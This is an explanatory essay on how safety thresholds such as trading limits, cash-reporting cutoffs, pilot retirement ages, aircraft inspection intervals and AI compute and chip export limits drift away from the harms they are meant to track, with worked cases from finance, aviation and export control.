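# Safety thresholds whose unit of measurement stops tracking the harm

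## The parts of a safety threshold and how its unit can drift

A safety threshold is a rule that triggers a duty, a block or a review when a measured quantity passes a set number. Examples include speed limits and limits on the size of a trade, the age of airline pilots and the computing power used to train an AI model. Rule writers rarely measure the harm itself, because nobody can measure a crash or a ruinous loss before it happens. They choose a measurable quantity that usually correlates with the harm, and the rule protects people only while that correlation holds.

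Suppose a firm forbids its traders to hold more than 1,000 shares of any one company. When the firm sets this limit, a share costs $50, so a trader can put $50,000 of the firm's money at risk. The share price later rises to $400, and the unchanged limit now allows $400,000. Then the company splits its stock ten for one, so that each old share becomes ten new ones at $40. Under the same rule, a trader can now hold only $40,000 worth, less than when the firm set the limit.

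Any threshold has six parts. In the share limit, the *harm* is a loss the firm cannot absorb. The *proxy*, the quantity that stands in for the harm, is the number of shares, and the *cutoff* is 1,000. The rule must also specify whether the count covers one trader, one account or the whole firm. The *window* is the period the count covers before it restarts or rolls forward, such as a single order or a full day. The last part is what happens when the count crosses the cutoff. A limit that blocks the order can protect the firm very differently from one with the same cutoff that sends an email to the risk desk.

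### Why rules use proxies

A rule can name the harm directly, and *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) examines the drawbacks of doing so. It compares the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, adopted in 1959, that retires airline pilots at 60 with two alternatives: a ban on any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, and a set of tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The "unreasonable risk" rule seems closest to the purpose, but people will interpret it in widely different ways, and each disputed case may need an expensive hearing. The tables might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to apply. The age limit needs no interpretation, so pilots can predict the result years ahead and the agency can check it from a document.

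The birthday rule misclassifies some pilots. It grounds healthy pilots of 60, who are *false alarms*, or harmless cases that the threshold catches. It also lets a pilot of 58 with a hidden illness keep flying, which is a *miss*, or a dangerous case that the threshold lets through. The FAA admitted that its data did not single out any particular age. But in 1981 a panel of the National Institute on Aging reviewed the available medical and simulator tests and found none that predicted loss of function well enough to replace age. In Diver's view, complaining about a crude proxy achieves nothing until somebody finds a better one. The international limit rose from 60 to 65 in 2006, and Alexandra Skores of CNN reported in *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age* that an airline proposal to raise it to 67 was rejected in 2025. The airlines' trade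 group, which had an interest in saying so, said the earlier increase had caused no rise in problems. If that is true, the old limit had produced mostly false alarms between 60 and 65.

AI regulators chose their main proxy, training compute, for similar reasons. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and Heim and Koessler defend its use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). It is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. It is also fairly hard to circumvent, since cutting compute generally makes the model less capable. Its weakness is that it measures risk only indirectly. Compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for its risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. Data on how people use a model after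 release may track risk better, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that such data may be difficult to collect. Regulators can allow for a weak proxy by attaching a light consequence to it. Heim and Koessler would let compute trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and base the choice of safeguards mostly on better evidence.

### Drift as arithmetic

Political scientists call what happened to the share limit "drift". *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) uses the term for a change in a policy's effects that comes from changed surroundings while the formal rules and their official interpretation stay the same. A standard example is a minimum wage that inflation erodes. For a threshold, *drift* can be defined more narrowly as a change in the relation between proxy and harm while the rule stays the same.

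In the simplest case the harm is proportional to the proxy:

harm = k × proxy

Here k is the *conversion rate*, the amount of potential harm that one unit of the proxy represents at a given time. A fixed cutoff c therefore permits harm up to k × c. To hold the permitted harm at a chosen level H, the firm has to set

c = H / k

and work it out again whenever k moves. In the share example k is the price and H is $50,000.

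| Share price (k) | Exposure that 1,000 shares permit | Cutoff that holds exposure at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | 1,000 shares |
| $400 | $400,000 | 125 shares |
| $40, after the split | $40,000 | 1,250 shares |

At $400 the old cutoff permits eight times the original harm, and after the split it permits a fifth less than the original. Slow drift also compounds. If k grows by 10% a year, a fixed cutoff permits double the original harm after a little over seven years. Traders are likely to complain if the limit becomes too tight but have no reason to if it becomes too loose.

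Most proxies are only statistically related to the harm, so drift changes the numbers of misses and false alarms. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 activities, of which 100 are dangerous, and the cutoff catches 90 of the dangerous ones along with 40 harmless ones, giving 10 misses and 40 false alarms. Then each unit of the proxy becomes more harmful, and another 80 activities turn dangerous, 60 of them below the cutoff and 20 above it. Misses rise to 70 and false alarms fall to 20. If each unit had become less harmful instead, false alarms would have risen. The proxy can also become less closely related to the harm. The cutoff might still catch 130 activities, but only 60 of the 100 dangerous ones, leaving 40 misses and 70 false alarms.

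These cases need different repairs. If the conversion rate has changed, a new cutoff can restore much of the old performance. If the link has weakened, moving the cutoff only trades misses for false alarms, and the regulator needs a better proxy or a second one. Heim and Koessler warn that a low compute cutoff may catch too much and a high one too little. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of compute-based weapons controls, goes further, arguing that a single compute cutoff is prone to both errors at once, with harmful systems below the line and systems with no route to weapons above it.

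### Three kinds of drift

The simplest kind of drift is a change in the conversion rate. A share is still the same slice of the company, but it costs more. Heim and Koessler describe a similar change in AI, where better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a model just under a fixed cutoff can do more each year. This is a reason to lower the cutoff, but they also give reasons to raise it, for instance if models above it turn out to pose little risk or if society gets better at withstanding attacks. People can therefore agree that k has changed but disagree about the direction.

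Sometimes the harm comes to depend on a quantity that the rule does not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the example of pre-training, the large first stage of training a language model. Early rules used pre-training compute to identify the most advanced models, but developers then got more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it is run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much. That was reasonable at the time, but it depended on that ratio staying low. Recalculating c = H/k helps little here, because the uncounted quantity can grow while the counted one stays the same.

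The counted unit can also change its meaning, as it does in a stock split. A split and a fall in price both lower k. But a split happens on a known date at a known ratio, so the cutoff can be corrected exactly (multiplied by ten for a ten-for-one split), whereas a price moves every day. Units of compute are less settled than shares. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, and that most training now uses floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point), though that could change. If developers switched to integer arithmetic, a rule that counted only floating-point operations would record a smaller number for the same training.

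### Errors that resemble drift

A cutoff may have been wrong from the first day. One test is to apply the rule to the conditions in which it was adopted. If it performs just as badly there, the fault is in the original choice. The pilot rule had weak evidence for the number 60 when it was adopted in 1959, and conditions also changed later. In 1959 airlines were bringing in jets, and the FAA doubted that retraining could break senior pilots of old habits. By 1983 no such upheaval was under way, a replacement pilot cost an estimated $250,000 to train, and between 500 and 1,000 pilots turned 60 each year. Such drift does not always mean that the number should change. Diver concluded that the rule now grounded more healthy pilots, but that more passengers would also be exposed if individual screening failed, and he would have kept the rule.

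A typing mistake can look like unit drift. If a clerk enters a $50,000 limit in a field that counts shares, the limit becomes 50,000 shares, or $2.5 million at $50 a share. The market hasn't changed, and entering the correct value fixes the mistake.

Gaming is harder to distinguish from drift. It is usually discussed under *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the idea into four mechanisms. It describes a regulator who cannot observe the true goal and so admits only cases that score above a cutoff on some metric.

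In the *regressional* variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects cases where the noise happens to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. A safety limit admits low scores, so the same effect favours cases whose danger the metric understates. In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a range where the metric's old relation to the goal no longer holds. The *causal* variant comes from the regulator's own intervention, as when windmills built where a model predicts strong wind can slow the wind. Only the *adversarial* variant involves gaming, which requires another party with different aims. The damage from hard selection also depends on how the errors are distributed. According to later formal work described in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if very large errors are common enough, pushing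 the metric further stops helping and then does harm, because the extreme scores come mostly from cases where the metric is badly wrong.

The rising share price fits under none of the four headings, since it would have risen without any limit on traders. This suggests a working test, which is whether the change would have happened without the rule. Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction when they class gains in algorithmic efficiency as gradual technical progress rather than active circumvention.

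### A hard case: the British "corset"

British banking in the 1970s is a hard case for that test. In December 1973 the authorities announced a limit on the growth of bank deposits, which soon became known as the corset. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had proposed it in an internal paper the month before. *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (Bank of England, 1982) describes how it worked. The harm was excessive growth of money and credit. The proxy was, roughly, each bank's interest-bearing sterling deposits, and the first cutoff allowed them to grow by 8% over six months. Banks with less than £3 million in these deposits, later £10 million, were exempt. The window was a three-month moving average. A bank that exceeded the cutoff had to lodge money with the Bank of England at no interest, starting at 5% of a small excess and rising to 50% of a large one.

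Banks soon found a way round it. A bank could guarantee a bill, a short-term IOU issued by its customer, and an investor outside the banking system would buy the bill. The customer got the money and the investor held something about as safe and saleable as a bank deposit certificate, but the deposit count did not rise because the bank had not taken a deposit to lend on. Bills held outside the banks grew from £710 million in the third quarter of 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. Exempt small banks also grew unusually fast.

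In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, the restrictions on moving money abroad. This let British residents deposit and borrow sterling at banks overseas, where the corset did not apply. The Governor asked British banks not to book business offshore to avoid the limit, but his request could not bind foreign banks.

By this point, drift and gaming were reinforcing each other. Every loan that moved into bills increased the amount of credit per pound of counted deposits, so gaming raised the conversion rate. The end of exchange controls, an outside change, opened a larger escape route than bills had.

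The end of the corset in June 1980 makes it possible to roughly separate responses to the rule from drift. Bills held outside the banks fell back to less than £500 million, so most of their growth had been a response to the rule. Offshore sterling business with British residents dipped by £0.2 billion in the next quarter and then recovered, and residents' offshore deposits rose from about 1% of domestic deposits to 2% after exchange controls ended. This shift looks like drift because it outlasted the rule. But a different banking rule gave banks a reason to book deposits abroad until August 1981, so response and drift can't be separated cleanly.

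Hansard (1981) records the Chancellor telling Parliament that all the corset achieved was to "make the published figures artificially low". The Bank of England disagreed in part, because in all three periods when the limit was in force, the rates banks offered for large deposits fell relative to their base rates, a sign that they were competing less hard for funds. The Bank was judging its own instrument, and it conceded that nobody could know what would have happened otherwise, but the change in rates is hard to explain if the effect was purely cosmetic. The Bank also thought that bringing the bills under the limit would have made matters worse, because analysts could estimate the bills and add them back to the money figures, whereas direct lending between companies would have been much harder to count.

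## Trading and reporting limits set in shares or dollars

US law requires brokers to set limits like the one in the share example, but lets them choose the numbers. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed this market access rule in 2010, when a customer's computer could send more than 1,000 orders a second. Some brokers let clients trade on an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, known as "naked" access. The rule requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches the market, and to block orders that would exceed "appropriate" preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Because the rule sets no cutoff, a broker could install every required check and still set the limits so high that almost no order would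 reach them.

### Merrill Lynch's order limits

Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014 because its trading limits let erroneous orders through, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). In one stock, which traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares.

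5,000,000 / 79,000 ≈ 63

A single order could therefore equal about 63 business days of trading. Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. Merrill cut those limits to 50,000 shares after the investigation began.

According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal summary of the case, most orders from the firm's desk serving institutional clients in July 2011 faced a block at $250 million as well as one at 5 million to 25 million shares. The dollar block added little protection. At $50 a share, an order for 5 million shares costs $250 million, so it would trigger both the dollar block and the lowest share block. For a $500 stock, the dollar block would trigger first, at 500,000 shares, but that is still more than six days of trading in a stock that trades 79,000 shares a day.

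The harmful orders were far smaller than Merrill's limits. In September 2012 a customer wanted an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco International spread over the day. A Merrill trader sent all of it for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm put an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys through the wrong algorithm, and the price fell by more than 99%, also within two seconds. The Qualys order was less than 8% of even the lowest share limit, and would have reached $250 million only at a share price above $656. In both cases the firm seems to have sent the right number of shares too fast. The harm depended on how many shares the firm tried to trade within seconds, compared with how many shares other traders were ready to buy or sell, and Merrill's size limits measured neither.

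The problem looks mostly like a limit set too high from the start rather than drift. If 5 million shares had been one day's trading when Merrill chose the number, daily volume in that stock must have fallen by 98% since then, and the SEC described no such fall. The limits were already too high in July 2011, more than a year before the disruptions the SEC counted. A parallel case brought by stock exchanges, *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, also found inadequate controls at various times in a period that began that month.

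Counting in shares made that mistake easier to make because the same limit could represent very different amounts of trading in different stocks. Five million shares might be a few hours' trading in one of the busiest stocks and three months' trading in a quiet one. Merrill's reviews would not have caught drift either, because the firm checked that the controls were in place and working as designed, but not whether the cutoffs were low enough to stop a bad order. Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty, then the largest under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

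### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of entering it as a dollar value. The system created a basket of 349 sell orders worth $444 billion.

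$444 billion / 58 million ≈ $7,655 per unit

This is close to the index price of $7,684.40 in the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Another field on the screen multiplied the quantity by the index price and should have revealed the error. But a data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

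The order then went through two systems. The first held the desk's limits, and the second ran the algorithms that traded on exchanges.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by the first system's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the second system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
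| Received by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

In its press release, the FCA counts the seven refused orders as blocked, so it gives the blocked amount as $255 billion and the rest as $189 billion. The first set of controls let $196 billion through.

Traders could dismiss a *soft block* with a click but could not override a *hard block*. The first system had hard blocks at $2 billion and at 200 million shares for each stock in a basket. Its soft blocks were tighter, at $50 million per stock, 30% of the stock's average daily volume, and $100 million for the whole basket. The error set off 711 warnings in one window, which showed 18 at a time. The trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. These included the $100 million basket warning, but market data was missing and the warning gave no total. A final confirmation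 box showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The algorithm sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion because it was designed to spread the orders over the rest of the day. It started at 08:56:40, and the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after noticing a strange position on another screen. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Merrill's much smaller orders had moved prices sharply because they reached the market all at once.

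The regulators concluded that Citigroup had lacked the right hard blocks. A $2 billion limit on each of 349 stocks still allows a basket of up to $698 billion. The bank's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the value of the whole basket, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled everything. A hard block at 95% of average daily volume would also have caught all 349 orders, whereas the dollar and share blocks in force caught 58. Citigroup already applied that volume block to orders sent straight to exchanges, but not to those sent through the algorithm. A lower dollar limit would have caught more than 58, and Citigroup later reduced the $2 billion limit to $250 million.

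The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, criticised the warnings because traders could easily click through them. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader told Citigroup that this pop-up appeared often. That year the bank's own auditors reported that managers did not monitor overrides of soft limits. Frequent false alarms may have taught traders to dismiss the window, so adding more warnings would probably have done little. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, reads the two notices as calling for hard blocks on basket value, value per stock, share of daily volume and distance from the market price. The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

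One of Citigroup's controls does look like a case of drift. It suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the cutoff from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% cutoff would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold. The higher cutoff may have been sensible in March 2020, but it stayed in place after the conditions that justified it had ended. Citigroup returned it to 5% four days after the incident.

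### Round lots: from one number to a scale

Regulators have also had to correct their own thresholds set in shares. US exchanges traditionally quoted most stocks in *round lots* of 100 shares. If someone offered to buy 250 shares, the exchange reported two lots. Only quotes of at least one round lot were protected, meaning that other trading venues generally could not trade at a worse price. The round lot is therefore a threshold that triggers a duty, and the harm this duty is meant to prevent is an investor getting a worse price than someone was offering.

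As share prices rose, orders worth more money fell below the round-lot threshold. At $2,000 a share, an offer to sell 99 shares, worth $198,000, did not count as a round lot. The SEC changed the definition to make more of these better-priced orders visible, as Law360's *Peeling Back the Layers of SEC's Equity Trading Reforms* explains. Cboe, an exchange operator, lists the new sizes in its *Round Lots Enhancements FAQ*. The last column shows the value of one lot across each price band.

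| Share price | Round lot | Value of one lot |
|---|---|---|
| $250 or less | 100 shares | Up to $25,000 |
| $250.01 to $1,000 | 40 shares | About $10,000 to $40,000 |
| $1,000.01 to $10,000 | 10 shares | About $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Above $10,000 | 1 share | More than $10,000 |

The new sizes took effect on 3 November 2025. FlexTrade, a trading software company, reported that the SEC went ahead with them but postponed related rules on price increments and fees by a year. Each stock's band depends on its average closing price over a month, according to Deloitte (2024), and exchanges update the sizes every May and November.

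This is only a rough version of c = H/k. H is about $10,000 at the bottom of each upper band, but a lot can be worth ten times as much at the top of the third band as at the bottom. The value of a lot also jumps at each boundary. At a share price of $250 a lot is worth $25,000, and at $251 it can be worth $10,040. Dividing $10,000 by each day's price would remove the jumps, but every stock would then have its own lot size, which would keep changing. Four sizes and two updates a year are easier for exchanges and traders to follow.

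### The $10,000 cash report

Setting a limit in dollars avoids the problem of changing share prices, but the dollar loses value through inflation. US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so that investigators can look for money laundering, drug trafficking and other crimes. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). To match its 1972 value, the threshold would have had to be about $72,880 in 2023.

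Unlike the share limit, which loosened as the price rose, the $10,000 reporting cutoff has tightened with inflation, because more and more ordinary transactions exceed it. The number of reports grew by about 62% between the 2002 and 2023 fiscal years, and the GAO says inflation may have contributed. It also calculated that a cutoff adjusted for inflation since 1972 would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

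In the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the head of the American Bankers Association called the cash reporting requirement outdated and inefficient. America's Credit Unions (2025), another trade group, asked the Treasury to raise the cutoff and link it to inflation, or to vary it by risk. House lawmakers made a similar request in a June 2026 letter, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). They cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the reports, and put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year. But that cost covers everything banks do under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, including cash reports.

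Investigators defend the current figure. The criminal investigation branch of the IRS, the US tax agency, says reports above a standard cutoff help it identify patterns and criminal networks. From fiscal years 2023 to 2025, its cases that used Bank Secrecy Act filings had a 98% conviction rate and led to more than $450 million in forfeited assets. These statistics also cover other filings, such as banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and they don't show how many cases would have failed without the reports of smaller cash transactions.

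The 5.4% figure also doesn't show whether the reports investigators opened were for small sums or large ones, and investigators cannot know in advance which reports they will need. The choice of cutoff depends most on how many useful reports fall between $10,000 and the new figure. The GAO thought that raising the cutoff could reduce the burden without making the reports less useful. But inflation alone can't determine the right cutoff. If people now make fewer large payments in cash, a $10,000 deposit may be more unusual than its buying power suggests, and the right cutoff could be well below $72,880.

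The main proposals in Congress would restore only part of the lost value. A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the cutoff to $30,000, about 41% of the GAO's 2023 figure, and then adjust it for consumer prices every five years. Its sponsor says in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* that this and related changes would cut the compliance burden by 60% to 80% and protect customers' privacy. The bill reached the full House in March 2026. A Senate bill from October 2025, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise the cutoff by the same amount.

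The Treasury could also act by itself. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, left an increase out of a related rule proposal, but its director told lawmakers in July 2026 that senior Treasury officials were discussing an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said higher cutoffs were under consideration and might depend on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). The general cutoff was still $10,000 at that point.

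FinCEN has gone in the other direction for some businesses. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money transfer and exchange businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Any cutoff also gives people a reason to split their deposits, and the Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026) lists transactions below $10,000 among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports.

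### Matching the unit to the harm

A dollar limit suits a harm that is itself a loss of dollars, such as a broker losing more than it can afford, but the limit has to apply to the right set of orders. The SEC's 2010 proposal gives the hypothetical example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. Because each order is worth only $6,000, no sensible limit on single orders would stop the algorithm, whether set in shares or dollars, so the broker needs a limit on the running dollar total.

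When the harm is a sudden price swing, an order's share of daily volume is usually a better guide than its size in shares or dollars, because it compares the order with the market that has to absorb it. But volume also changes, and a long-run average overstates how much the market can absorb on a quiet day. A newly listed stock has no such average. A daily figure also gives little indication of how fast an order is executed, and speed was the problem with Merrill's Tyco order.

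The value of a fixed number of shares changes with every split and price change, but a share limit can catch mistakes that a value limit misses. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. Both orders are worth 610,000 yen at the price typed, so a value limit calculated from that price could not have distinguished them. A share limit could have, and so could checking the order's price against the market, as the SEC suggested. A share limit also works when price data is missing, as it was for Citigroup's basket warning.

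## Aircraft inspections and chip export limits that counted the wrong quantity

Merrill Lynch's limits were based on an accurate count of shares, but the damage depended on how fast the orders reached the market. Aircraft inspectors and export officials also correctly measured the quantity named in their rules, but the danger depended on a different quantity.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had just levelled off at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out and killed her. The pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive.

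The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (1989) put the aircraft's age at 35,496 flight hours and 89,680 flights. The flights averaged about 24 minutes because Aloha mostly flew between islands. Metal fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights, and an extra hour of cruising adds very little. The skin stretches each time the cabin is pressurized and relaxes on each descent, and the repeated stretching makes cracks grow from the rivet holes.

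Boeing had designed the 737 for 51,000 flight hours and 75,000 flights. The aircraft had used 70% of its design hours and 120% of its design flights.

Inspection intervals had the same problem. Boeing recommended a heavy structural inspection every 20,000 flight hours, which is about 29,400 flights at the ratio in its design figures (about 1.5 flights an hour). Aloha's interval of 15,000 hours was more cautious when measured in hours, but at this aircraft's ratio it came to about 37,900 flights, 29% more than Boeing's. To match Boeing's interval in flights, Aloha would have needed an inspection about every 11,600 hours.

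Flights are also only a proxy. The investigators noted that on some of the shortest routes the cabin never reached full pressure, so the aircraft had been through fewer full pressure cycles than flights. The hours-based interval suited an average airline but was wrong for Aloha from the start, because Aloha's routes had always been short. The case therefore differs a little from drift in the strict sense, where a measure goes wrong over time.

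The Board mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to detect cracks and failed glue in the joints between the skin panels. On early 737s the glue often bonded poorly, which let in moisture and corrosion and shifted the load onto the rivets. The Board also criticised Aloha's management for poor supervision, and Boeing and the FAA for never producing a complete repair. In 1987 the FAA had ordered an inspection for these cracks and set the deadline in landings, which was the right unit. But the order covered only some of the joints Boeing had proposed to check, and it did not cover the joint that failed. Counting flights would have brought the heavy inspections forward, but inspectors could still have missed the cracks.

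### Computers measured in theoretical operations

The US restricts exports of powerful computers because foreign armed forces can use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they worked out from its specifications without running it. They took the number of operations per second and multiplied it by a factor for the length of the numbers involved:

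1/3 + (bits / 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds.

Sellers needed a licence to export computers above the cutoff to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Successive administrations repeatedly raised the cutoff.

| Year | Cutoff for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
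| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

This is a 27-fold rise in six years, a doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that a fixed number would soon have covered common business machines, much as the $10,000 cash report came to cover ordinary payments. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, in a 1998 study of these controls for the US government, argued that a cutoff is workable only if it is above the speed of machines sold so widely that no government can keep track of them, and below the speed that the most worrying military work requires. If those widely sold machines become faster than the military work requires, no cutoff can meet both conditions.

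Raising the cutoff dealt with false alarms but not with a growing source of misses. MTOPS rated each machine separately and did not account for how many machines a buyer could connect. Engineers were learning to link many cheap computers into a cluster that could do the work of a restricted one. The GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines had become ineffective, partly because of clustering.

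In 2006 officials replaced MTOPS with a unit that counted only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that scientific simulations usually need. AI later moved to lower precision, which neural networks tolerate and which lets chips perform far more operations per second. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones. Because the 2006 unit was designed around weapons simulation, it excluded the 16-bit operations that accounted for most of the chip's value for AI.

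### October 2022: chip speed and link speed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced limits specifically for AI chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give its armed forces the best commercial AI technology. Restricting only military buyers would therefore have achieved little, so BIS restricted the chips instead.

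A chip needed a licence if it reached two cutoffs at once. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Counting link speed was sensible because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave chips idle. But a seller could escape the rule by reducing either number below its cutoff, and would naturally reduce the one that mattered less to customers.

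Nvidia did so within about a month. Its A800 had the full arithmetic speed of the A100 but a link speed of 400 GB/s instead of 600. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the newer H100, reducing the link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s in the H800.

Programmers could make up for part of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its 2024 technical report, engineers scheduled communication to run at the same time as calculation. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15%, to manage the traffic and left the rest for calculation.

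### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later BIS rewrote the test. The new rule removed link speed as a criterion, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported, and it took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure became *total processing performance* (TPP):

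TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step of a neural network, and the 2 counts it as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result applies. The A100 can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers:

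TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but b is half as large, so its score is the same. Multiplying by b prevents a chip from scoring higher just by doing less precise arithmetic.

Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever its link speed. That covered the A800 and the H800. BIS also added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a seller could have split one restricted chip into two smaller ones and sold both. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. It also covered less dense chips if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

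Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted into the remaining gap. Its TPP was 2,368, just below 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below 3.2. Nvidia's published specifications show what it gave up and what it kept:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
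| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP. But the export rules no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. The rules had never limited memory bandwidth, so the H20 could have faster memory than the H100.

### Why memory bandwidth began to matter

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. It matters most when people use a language model that somebody has already trained. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. For a single user, the memory therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

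H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

At this task, the H20 can beat a chip with almost seven times its TPP. Its advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. The H20 was also much weaker for training.

The 2023 rule suited a period when training seemed to be the main concern. Developers then came to rely more on inference compute, both for long chains of reasoning and for generating practice data. TPP still measured arithmetic accurately, but a chip's usefulness to developers increasingly depended on its memory.

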